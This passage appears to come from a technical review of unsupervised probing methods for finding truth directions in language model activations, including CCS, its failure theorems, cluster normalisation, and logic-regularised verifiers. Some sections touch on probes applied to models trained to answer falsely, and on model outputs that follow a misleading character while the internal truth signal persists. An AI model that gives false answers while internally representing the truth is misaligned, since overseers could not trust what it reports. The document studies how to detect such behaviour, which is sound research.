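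Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy under both labelings of each test set and reported the higher one. This uses a small amount of outside information, equivalent to one binary choice per test set. It also means that the reported accuracy can't be below 50%, even for a useless probe. Burns and colleagues suggest that conjunctions could settle the choice without labels, and *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky and colleagues, 2023) puts this idea into practice.

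### The 2022 experiment

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, textual inference, story completion, question answering and common sense. They compared CCS with two reference points. The first, calibrated zero-shot, takes answers from the model's output probabilities and sets the threshold so that half of the predictions go to each label. The second, a logistic regression probe trained on the correct answers, serves as a ceiling. The table also includes a third method, the top principal component. It gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the datasets and about nine prompt wordings for each.

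| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |

The means exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beats zero-shot by 4 points on average, but T5 accounts for more than half of that gain, and CCS did worse than zero-shot on RoBERTa. The labelled probe scored 12.5 points higher than CCS, so the activations contained a lot of information that CCS did not find. All six models are old, and we can't infer from these figures how CCS would perform on a current one.

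Two further results suggest that the probe found more than a quirk of each dataset. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% when tested on other datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. CCS also sometimes worked when trained on a single contrast pair, although the results varied a lot between datasets.

Burns and colleagues also checked that CCS does more than recover the model's outputs. They used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words, gave it reviews with no masked words, and put the label in the middle of the prompt. The model's outputs at the end of such a prompt are unlikely to be informative. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews, against 71.6% for a zero-shot method adapted to this setting.

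The misleading-prefix test, in which the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own zero-shot answers fell by 9.5 points and the probe's did not fall, is harder to interpret. The prefix contained absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. But a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than the falsehoods. The probe's result also depended on using the encoder, the half of the model that reads the input. On the decoder, which writes the output, the probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as that of the zero-shot answers.

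*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) reports a more direct test on models trained to give false answers in certain contexts. Probes on the middle layers generalised well from truthful examples to untruthful ones, whether they were trained with supervised or unsupervised losses.

### What the consistency term contributes

The top principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. Burns and colleagues computed it for the differences h̃⁺ − h̃⁻ and classified each question by the sign of its difference along that direction. This method has no sigmoid, consistency term or confidence term, yet its accuracy averaged 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

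The CCS formula seems to have contributed about one point of accuracy. Most of the accuracy came from the contrast pairs and the separate normalisation, which leave little in the difference vectors except what changes with the answer. Fry and colleagues compared several losses and reached the same conclusion. Logical consistency still matters, because the difference between two answers is only meaningful if whoever builds the pair knows that the answers exclude each other.

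The principal component also contains a consistency term of its own. Let s⁺ = θ·h̃⁺ and s⁻ = θ·h̃⁻ be the scores of the two texts along a direction θ of length 1. The squared difference expands to

(s⁺ − s⁻)² = (s⁺)² + (s⁻)² − 2s⁺s⁻

The last part is large when the two scores have opposite signs. The research group EleutherAI, describing a related probing method called VINC-S, also views this part, averaged over the pairs, as encouraging negation consistency. The first two parts reward any direction that gives large scores, whether or not the scores have opposite signs.

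Invented scores for one contrast pair along three possible directions show how the choice of formula matters:

| Direction | s⁺ | s⁻ | (s⁺ + s⁻)² | (s⁺ − s⁻)² | s⁺s⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite, far apart | 2 | −2 | 0 | 16 | −4 |
| Opposite, close together | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Same side, far apart | 6 | 1 | 49 | 25 | 6 |

A truth direction should look like the first row. The consistency term roughly measures the squared sum of the two scores, since the two readouts add up to 1 when the scores add up to 0 (taking b = 0). Minimising it cannot separate the first row from the second, in which the texts hardly differ. Minimising the product of the scores selects the first row, whereas maximising their squared difference, as the principal component does, selects the third.

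Fry and colleagues propose a loss that mixes the two squares, called midpoint-displacement:

L_MD = (λ − 1) · mean of (s⁺ − s⁻)² + λ · mean of (s⁺ + s⁻)²

At λ = 0 the loss is the principal component method, and at λ = ½ it equals twice the average product. Values of λ between 0.90 and 0.99 gave the directions most similar to those of CCS, so CCS behaves like a loss that mostly penalises the sum and gives a little weight to the difference. At λ = 0.98, the three rows above have losses of −0.32, −0.0008 and 47.5, so the small weight on the difference is enough to give the first row a lower loss than the second. The match with CCS is only approximate, since the average cosine similarity between the two methods' directions was 0.63, compared with 0.78 between separate runs of CCS.

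They tested these losses on five datasets, using DeBERTa, GPT-Neo and both halves of UnifiedQA:

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 63.9 |
| CCS | 71.1 |
| Midpoint-displacement, λ chosen to imitate CCS | 71.8 |
| Top principal component | 73.1 |
| Midpoint-displacement, λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6 |
| Labelled probe | 86.7 |

The researchers used labels to choose λ, so the 75.6% is not an unsupervised result. CCS scored only about 7 points higher than random directions, which involve no training. Choosing the better labeling lifts random directions above 50%, but on DeBERTa they averaged about 81% on both review datasets, so sentiment must have affected a large part of those difference vectors. CCS beat the principal component on UnifiedQA's decoder, by 83.1% to 75.3%, but lost to it on DeBERTa, by 77.4% to 86.1%.

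### Why the confidence term matters more than expected

Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to rule out probes that give a readout of 0.5 for every statement. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the term has other effects too. They trained CCS probes on the 16th layer of Llama-2-7B, starting from 30 random directions for each dataset, and then removed one term at a time from the loss. They used a symmetrical version of the confidence term, which also falls to zero when either readout is 1.

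On the five datasets where CCS worked well, average accuracy ranged from 87% to 100% with both terms. It ranged from 81% to 100% with only the confidence term and from 60% to 70% with only the consistency term. Training with the confidence term alone probably doesn't collapse here because the vectors average zero and the probe has no constant b, so the probe cannot reject every text.

Schouten and Bloem then tried to prevent the degenerate solution in other ways, by fixing the length of θ and removing the directions along which the training vectors do not vary. Without the confidence term, accuracy stayed between 58% and 77%. The probes trained on consistency alone had converged on directions along which the activations hardly vary, as in the second row of the table of scores. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, and truth is often one of these when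 the texts are contrast pairs.

*Calibrated Contrast-Consistent Search*, a Stanford student project by Tao, McCann and Calero Forero, found that the confidence term mattered less. They dropped the term when testing DeBERTa on film reviews, and randomly switched off part of the network during training. Accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 86.1% for ordinary CCS. But an untrained probe already reached 76.8% in that setting, so almost any reasonable loss would have done well there. The Llama experiments are the better test.

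Schouten and Bloem think the loss should measure whether the sum of the two scores is small relative to the scores themselves, and high variation is only a proxy for this. One of their formulas amounts to minimising the average product s⁺s⁻. The exact solution is an eigenvector of a matrix, so the result does not depend on a random starting point. On one inference dataset, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the starting point, while the exact solution reached 82%.

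Their results also show when the consistency term is worth having. On activations from the answer token, the top principal component came within about two points of CCS's median on seven of nine datasets. On activations from the full stop after the answer, it failed badly on three (accuracy in per cent):

| Dataset, full-stop activations | CCS, median | Top principal component | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
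| Number comparisons | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Cities and countries | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 93 |
| IMDB film reviews | 88 | 87 | 89 |

Information about truth was present in all four cases, but in the first three it was not the largest difference between the paired texts. For the cities, the second principal component was 97% accurate, and for the comparisons the fourth was 94% accurate. The consistency term picks the right component without the labels that would be needed to pick it by accuracy. The one-point gap in the 2022 experiment probably understates what the term can do, because truth was already the most prominent difference in most of that experiment's cases.

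The eigenvectors also help diagnose failures. On COPA, a dataset about cause and effect, the leading eigenvector separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, while the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. Other researchers have proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the CCS loss.

### Readouts are not probabilities

The confidence term pushes the readouts towards 0 and 1 whether or not the evidence is strong, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them in a further loss. On film reviews, Tao and colleagues found that the average squared gap between prediction and correct answer was 0.107 for CCS and 0.055 for a probe trained on labels. When they removed the confidence term, the readouts clustered around 0.5.

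Fry and colleagues give a starker example from UnifiedQA on a set of yes–no questions. The encoder probe gave confident readouts but was right 52.3% of the time, while the decoder probe gave readouts close to 0.5 and was right 97.8% of the time. They recommend not interpreting the readouts as probabilities, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* also treats the scores as relative magnitudes. The penalties for implications and conjunctions assume probabilities, so they may not be meaningful for CCS readouts.

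## Does a consistent direction mark truth?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) rewards a probe for giving confident, opposite readouts to the two texts of a contrast pair. A probe that tracks truth can do this, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe tracking any other yes-or-no property of the questions can do it equally well. They also found that CCS sometimes learns one of these other properties in practice.

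### Two theorems about the loss

Let h be any rule that gives each question a 0 or a 1. It could record whether the question mentions an animal, or it could be the result of a coin toss. The first theorem is that the probe defined by

p(x⁺) = h(q)  and  p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

has the lowest possible loss, and that its answers are exactly h. To prove it, substitute these readouts into the two terms of the loss:

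L_consistency = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

L_confidence = min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0

The confidence term is zero because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is 0. The final prediction is ½[h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))], which equals h(q). The proof does not depend on what the questions are about, so each of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 questions with 0 and 1 has a probe with zero loss.

A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach this result. The second theorem also covers probes with intermediate readouts. Take any probe p, whose answer to question q is f_p(q), and any other set of answers g(q). Then the probe

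p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f_p(q) ⊕ g(q)], where a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

has the same loss as p but gives the answers g. The part in square brackets is 0 if the two answers agree and 1 if they differ. Where they agree, p′ keeps both readouts. Where they differ, it replaces each readout r with 1 − r, which reverses the answer.

This replacement doesn't affect the consistency term, because if two readouts miss a sum of 1 by some amount, their complements miss it by the same amount. But it can change the original confidence term, which is small only when a readout is close to 0. Readouts of 0.8 and 0.3 cost 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, while their complements, 0.2 and 0.7, cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to prefer low readouts, so they use a symmetrical term instead:

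L_confidence = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻))²

Both pairs then cost 0.05, and the theorem holds.

In the example below, the original probe answers all four questions correctly. The new answers, g, record whether each question has an even number of words.

| Question | Original readouts | Original answer | Even number of words? | New readouts | Loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
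| Are cats mammals? | 0.9, 0.2 | Yes | No | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Is iron a metal? | 0.8, 0.3 | Yes | Yes | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0.2, 0.9 | No | Yes | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Are whales fish? | 0.3, 0.7 | No | No | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.09 |

Neither theorem proves that training will produce such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may not even be able to express it. If the activations have more dimensions than there are training texts, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of those texts, but a probe fitted to random labels would not generalise to new questions. The theorems do undermine one argument for the method, that few properties other than truth could satisfy its loss. Which property a probe detects must then depend on other factors, such as the prompt, the optimiser and how prominent each feature is in the activations.

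### Distracting features

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distracting features to the prompts of three models: T5-11B, an instruction-tuned version of it called T5-FLAN-XXL, and Chinchilla 70B. They trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss. Farquhar and colleagues also tested the top principal component and k-means, which sorts the difference vectors into two groups. The results are evidence that the failure can happen, but all three models date from 2022 or earlier, so we can't infer how often it would happen in a current model.

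In the simplest experiment, each film-review prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, and both texts in a contrast pair had the same word. On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods fell to chance accuracy (50%) at classifying the reviews. The principal component and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead, and a substantial number of CCS runs did so with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the representations still contained the sentiment information. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL. It was also weaker on a topic-classification dataset, where the principal component and k-means still found the right answers in Chinchilla.

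A word shared by both texts in a pair can still affect the difference between them. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest that this happens because a model may represent a combination of two features as a separate feature. Suppose that, along some direction, the label "positive" adds 4 in "Banana" prompts but only 2 in "Shed" prompts, and that "negative" subtracts the same amounts. The average is 3 for all the positive texts and −3 for all the negative ones. Subtracting these averages leaves 1 and −1 for a "Banana" pair, and −1 and 1 for a "Shed" pair. The two texts in each pair now have opposite scores whose order depends only on the random word, which makes the direction a version of the probe in the first theorem.

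A second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt introduced a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, and said that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a simpler feature, one that detects whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match, would give the same results, so the probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

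In the third experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a passage from two options, and the prompt never stated Alice's opinion about that passage. It included worked examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and it explained that she opposed capitalism and avoided the word "company". On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while classifying other topics well. The simpler methods, the principal component and k-means, remained accurate on companies.

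Laurito and colleagues could not replicate this result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, no CCS run learned Alice's answers, and the top principal component classified every company passage correctly. They suspect that the feature is less prominent in smaller models. Mistral-7B's own answers did follow Alice, and its accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%. Here the probe recovered the correct topic even though the model's output followed Alice, as the method is meant to do.

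In the last of these experiments, Farquhar and colleagues varied only the instructions and added no distraction. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt just asked whether an answer was true. Another told the model to interpret the question literally and avoid myths, and a third said that these same instructions had been given to a "Professor Smith". On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were less accurate with the first prompt than with the other two. The differences were less systematic on the other models. Researchers who lack labels have no principled way to choose between such prompts, even though the choice affects the result.

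### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues also propose a fix, which removes distracting features before the probe is trained. Their method first averages the two vectors of each contrast pair. Truth and the label word push the two vectors in opposite directions, so their effects should cancel in the average, while the effect of a random word or a character's opinion that appears in both texts remains. A clustering algorithm then groups the averages, and the vectors are normalised as in Burns and colleagues' method, but separately within each group. In the toy example, the positive texts in the "Banana" group average 4 and those in the "Shed" group average 2, so subtracting each group's average leaves only zeros along that direction.

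The table shows accuracy in per cent for Mistral-7B. The first two rows use film reviews. The last three use CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims, because Laurito and colleagues considered too many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous.

| Prompts | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Principal component | Principal component with cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
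| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Simple instructions | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Literal instructions | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| Professor Smith | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Cluster normalisation recovers much of the accuracy lost to random words. When the prompt states Alice's opinion, the method helps CCS but does almost nothing for the principal component. The gains also appeared on most of the other five models, although Phi-2 did worse with the method when the prompt contained Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues generally found that Alice's opinion affected the ordinary probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

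The method does not change the effect of the instructions. The labelled probe recovered the information equally well with all three prompts, scoring 81% each time, so the instructions may only have changed how prominent the information was. Laurito and colleagues instead interpret the effect as a change in whose knowledge the model is simulating, and state that their method cannot separate a model's own knowledge from simulated knowledge.

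Cluster normalisation depends on the clusters matching the distraction. It could also do harm if most questions in a cluster had the same right answer, because normalising them would remove information about truth, as it does in an unbalanced dataset. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* later tested the method on maths problems where the prompt mentioned a professor's opinion, and found no appreciable benefit for either CCS or the principal component.

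### Harder tests in 2026

The same paper, published in February 2026, argues that researchers have mostly evaluated unsupervised methods on convenient data. In a typical benchmark, truth is the most prominent feature, half the answers are correct, and every question has an answer. The paper's datasets remove these conditions one at a time. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B without post-training.

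The researchers compared probes trained with CCS, probes that used the top principal component, bootstrapped prompting, and an "easy-to-hard" probe. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, then labels again with those labels in its prompt. Earlier work had found that this was about as accurate as prompting with labels from Internal Coherence Maximization and took much less compute. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on labelled comparisons of numbers and then tested on the harder task. For the fully unsupervised probes, the researchers used labels to decide which end of the direction meant "true", as Burns and colleagues had done.

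To test prominent features other than truth, they took pairs of solutions to maths problems from GSM8K, one correct and one incorrect, and gave one of the two an extra feature at random:

| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution's answer | Falls by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Changes by less than 5 points |
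| Past or future tense | Changes by less than 2 points |

The professor probably matters more than the verb tense because the feature is more prominent in the model.

The methods made similar errors on natural data. LIAR is a dataset of political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. With prompts about leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. With prompts about accuracy, the same was true of every method except ensembles of principal components. Another test used prompts about whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least about as closely as explicitness. A probe could have a very low consistency loss even if it tracked a property other than the one in the prompt.

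The second group of tests varied the proportion of correct examples in the training set. When every GSM8K solution was correct, CCS and the principal component did much worse than on balanced data, as expected from how normalisation works. When every solution was incorrect, they did as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers. A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. The score was the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70B model scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87. The same probe scored 0.67 on the 8B model.

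The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method should give intermediate scores to the opinions and extreme scores to the solutions. The researchers measured this by

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / Var(X)

where G contains the scores for the maths solutions, and X is an equal mixture of those scores and the scores for the opinions. It approaches 1 if the opinions all have scores near the maths average, and equals 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means that the opinion scores are spread about 82% as widely as the maths scores. Some of these methods ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones with a score of more than 0.8, so they were competent at the maths and still overconfident about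 the opinions. CCS failed in another way, because it largely separated the examples by the dataset they came from.

The two hopes in the title are possible remedies. One is to train a probe on the hidden states of a frozen model with the loss α·L_logic + β·L_fact, where L_logic is the CCS loss on the unlabelled hard task and L_fact is a cross-entropy loss on labelled easy examples. The logical term is meant to find features that matter in the hard task, and the factual term is meant to exclude those unrelated to truth.

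The other proposed remedy is to combine 128 or 256 probes, assuming that at least one of them has found the intended feature. One version reverses a probe's votes unless the probe agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. Another version combines both remedies by giving more weight to the probes that do best on the labelled easy task.

The remedies sometimes helped, but none was reliable. They did best on LIAR, where the ensembles of principal components were the only methods to favour accuracy over political leaning. Every ensemble and combined loss confused explicitness with toxicity, and none reached a relative confidence of 0.6. On the command sequences, the combined loss was apparently among the methods that scored no higher than 0.75, while a probe trained on the labelled easy examples alone scored 0.87, so adding the CCS term seems to have made the probe worse.

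The study did not test fine-tuning methods, so it does not show how well fine-tuning on labels from Internal Coherence Maximization would work on these datasets. Some of the data are also artificial, especially the mixture of maths and politics. The researchers' main worry is still hard to dismiss, because people would use unsupervised methods where they have no reliable labels, and so no direct way to notice that a probe had found the wrong feature.

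### Statements that are neither true nor false

The overconfidence about political opinions is part of a wider problem. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* reports that probes with only two classes frequently and confidently misclassify statements that are neither true nor false. The confidence term in CCS encourages this.

How to classify such statements also affects probes that learn from labels. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, changed the definition of "true", and trained it again on the same activations. They used statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Besides ordinary true and false ones, these included two kinds of statement with no real-world truth value:

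- Unfamiliar statements use invented names that no training text should contain, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."
- Familiar statements come from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean."

In the original task, unfamiliar and fictional statements both counted as not true. The researchers then moved one kind into the "true" class, retrained the probe, and checked whether it still accepted the statements that were actually true. Across 16 models, counting the unfamiliar statements as true reversed up to 40% of the probe's judgements, with the largest effect on word definitions. Counting the fictional statements as true reversed at most 8.2%.

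The 40% figure seems to be a worst case. A revised version of the paper, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, covers 21 models and reports the median share of true statements that the retrained probe rejects. This share stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions. The difference between unfamiliar and fictional statements was less regular. A separate test used no probe and changed the models' context instead of the labels. For cities and word definitions, the median share of true judgements that the models withdrew was 49% to 67% with unfamiliar statements and 17% to 34% with fictional ones.

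The activations did not change in the probe experiments, so any shift came from the labels. A loss that uses a labelled probe therefore depends on how doubtful statements are labelled, although that choice may look like a minor detail of the dataset. The statements that models withdrew often involved ambiguous names, rare words or borderline categories, such as whether a violin is a string.

### The model's knowledge and a character's

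A probe that passes all these tests and finds consistent beliefs about the right subject might still not have found the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues use "knowledge" to mean the information about the world that a model's weights encode and that lets it predict successfully. A model also predicts internet text better if it represents what other people believe, including political groups, followers of superstitions and famous individuals. An astrologer who accepts "Mars affects careers" will reject "Mars does not affect careers", so a direction that tracks the astrologer's beliefs satisfies the negation penalty just as well as one that tracks the facts.

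Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing many people's beliefs helps a model predict text. They expect methods with further consistency conditions to have the same difficulty. Their experiments with Alice give this conjecture only limited support, since the matching-words explanation remains possible.

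Later work offers better evidence that truth directions depend on the role a model is playing. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* studies long conversations, but it also reports a simpler test of its factuality probe for Gemma 3 27B. The researchers told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. Factual and non-factual answers then swapped places along the probe's direction, so the direction may have tracked the answer the model was expected to give. Training the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts produced a direction that was stable under this instruction.

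That more robust direction reversed during the conversations about chakras and consciousness. The researchers replayed these conversations from a script as if Gemma had written them, but a conversation that Gemma did produce had a similar effect. In a scripted debate between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the readings along the direction oscillated after a few turns. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. This pattern fits the idea that the representations follow the role the model has taken on, although the researchers do not claim to have proved it.

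Labels from more contexts can exclude some of the wrong candidates, as they did for opposite day. But labels record what people know, so they cannot show which remaining candidate is the model's own knowledge. As Farquhar and colleagues note, nobody has a well-defined procedure for determining what a model knows, and labels would be hardest to obtain for a model that knows things people do not.

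## Do more logical constraints help?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses only one logical relation, the one between a statement and its negation. Its loss doesn't determine which end of the learned direction means "true", and many properties other than truth also satisfy it. Adding conjunctions or other logical relations can determine which end means "true", but it rules out only some of the other properties.

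### Conjunction as a sign test

Let A be "Iron is a metal", which is true, and let B be "Whales are fish", which is false. The statement "Iron is a metal and whales are fish" is then false. Reversing a truth direction swaps 1 and 0 throughout:

| Labelling | A | B | A and B | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Reversed | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |

The reversed labelling is impossible because a conjunction cannot be true when one of its parts is false. The readout for "A and B" exceeds the readout for A by 1, so the conjunction penalty is 1. Reversing the labels of a statement and its negation, by contrast, changes (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is equally consistent.

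The test works only if one part is true and the other false. If both are true, flipping the values (1, 1, 1) gives (0, 0, 0), which is also possible. Implications can break the symmetry too. If A implies B, A can be false while B is true, but not the other way round.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose using conjunctions to determine the probe's sign without labels. CCS first divides the statements into two groups. Two statements from different groups must have opposite truth values, whichever group is true, so their conjunction is false and their disjunction is true. The false group is therefore the one where the probe puts the conjunction. Because one sign applies to the whole probe, a researcher can take a majority vote over many pairs.

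Burns and colleagues say this is possible in principle if the model can handle conjunctions. A majority vote corrects random errors, but it does not help if the model systematically puts conjunctions on the wrong side. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) instead breaks the same symmetry by pretraining the probe.

Conjunction constraints are less effective at ruling out rival properties. Suppose a dataset has 100 simple statements and 50 conjunctions of them. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem implies that the negation loss allows all 2¹⁵⁰ labellings. Adding the conjunction constraint leaves 2¹⁰⁰, because the simple statements can still take any values, which then determine the values of the conjunctions. The constraint excludes many surface properties, such as having an even number of words, but not the opinions of a character who reasons consistently.

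### A verifier with three constraints

*Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents LoVer, the most developed attempt to add constraints. LoVer chooses among a model's answers. It extends CCS from yes–no questions to any question whose final answer a program can extract. Training uses no labels and leaves the language model frozen.

For each question, the model writes several solutions. LoVer makes two copies of each solution, adding "This is a true answer." to one and "This is a false answer." to the other. For each copy, a small neural network with two hidden layers converts the last token's hidden representation in a middle layer into a readout. Let pᵢ⁺ and pᵢ⁻ be the two readouts for solution i.

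The first part of the loss, L_nega, is the two-term negation loss of CCS, added up over the solutions.

The second part groups the solutions by final answer and penalises differences within each group. If three solutions to a maths problem all end in 18, they should have the same readouts:

L_intra = Σ over pairs i, j in the same group of [(pᵢ⁺ − pⱼ⁺)² + (pᵢ⁻ − pⱼ⁻)²]

The third part requires exactly one of the M different answers to be correct. It picks one solution at random from each group and uses their readouts p₁, …, p_M for the "true" copies:

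L_inter = (p₁ + … + p_M − 1)² + H, where H = −Σₖ rₖ ln rₖ and rₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + … + p_M)

H is the entropy of the readouts after rescaling them to add up to 1. It is largest when they are all equal and zero when only one is nonzero. Wang and colleagues added it because, with only the squared term, the readouts tended to become uniform. Three readouts of ⅓ add up to 1 but don't favor any answer. The table gives the loss for a question with three different answers, the first of which is correct.

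| Readouts for the three answers | Squared term | Entropy | L_inter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0, 1, 1 (reversed) | 1 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| 1, 1, 1 (accept all) | 4 | 1.10 | 5.10 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 (reject all) | 0.94 | 1.10 | 2.04 |
| 0, 1, 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reversed readouts have a higher loss than the correct ones, so the third constraint can determine the sign, as a conjunction does. With M answers, reversing a correct set of readouts changes their sum from 1 to M − 1, which is still 1 if there are only two answers. For yes–no questions, something else must therefore determine the sign, such as questions on which all the solutions agree. For those questions, M is 1, and the loss requires the verifier to accept the only answer. The last row has zero loss, so this formula does not separate a correct answer from a wrong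 one.

To choose an answer, LoVer combines the two readouts for each solution into one estimate, as CCS does, and then scores each group. LoVer (max) uses the highest estimate in the group, while LoVer (sum) adds the estimates together. If every solution had the same estimate, LoVer (sum) would choose the most frequent answer, as majority voting does.

### What the constraints gained

Wang and colleagues tested LoVer on two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and iGSM) and two sets of knowledge questions. The labelled verifier in the table is the same network trained on correct answers. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

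| Model | Dataset | Majority voting | LoVer (max) | LoVer (sum) | Labelled verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | GSM8K | 43.82 | 50.41 | 53.14 | 61.18 |
| mistral-7b | iGSM | 34.50 | 28.75 | 41.25 | 44.50 |
| mistral-7b | HotpotQA | 76.86 | 74.24 | 77.95 | 82.96 |
| mistral-7b | MMLU-Pro | 41.07 | 40.36 | 41.82 | 41.93 |
| llama-8b | GSM8K | 75.96 | 70.60 | 79.97 | 83.24 |
| llama-8b | iGSM | 39.00 | 39.00 | 42.50 | 43.75 |
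| llama-8b | HotpotQA | 81.00 | 81.04 | 83.80 | 82.96 |
| llama-8b | MMLU-Pro | 50.58 | 52.65 | 55.61 | 55.86 |
| qwen-7b | GSM8K | 89.46 | 83.47 | 91.43 | 92.11 |
| qwen-7b | iGSM | 51.00 | 48.25 | 52.00 | 54.25 |
| qwen-7b | HotpotQA | 83.41 | 81.41 | 82.75 | 83.62 |
| qwen-7b | MMLU-Pro | 57.00 | 59.28 | 61.24 | 61.13 |

LoVer (sum) averages 63.6%, compared with 60.3% for majority voting and 65.6% for the labelled verifier, which is a good result for a method without labels. Wang and colleagues state that LoVer (sum) is the most accurate unsupervised method in every setting, but majority voting beats it on HotpotQA with qwen-7b by 0.66 points, or three of the 458 test questions.

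LoVer (max), which ignores how often an answer occurs, averages 59.1%, slightly below majority voting. The readouts alone are therefore no better than counting answers, and they help mainly when used to weight the votes.

To measure each constraint's contribution, Wang and colleagues removed one part of the loss at a time, using mistral-7b:

| Loss | GSM8K, sum | GSM8K, max | MMLU-Pro, sum | MMLU-Pro, max |
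|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 53.14 | 50.41 | 41.82 | 40.36 |
| Without L_nega | 51.78 | 34.79 | 40.07 | 37.37 |
| Without L_intra | 52.76 | 44.20 | 41.75 | 40.00 |
| Without L_inter | 49.96 | 38.13 | 38.15 | 35.44 |

The constraint that exactly one answer is correct matters most in three of the four columns. The exception is LoVer (max) on GSM8K, where removing the negation loss does more harm. Requiring agreement within groups contributes little except in that column, where it adds about 6 points. Wang and colleagues suggest this constraint may be too strict, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

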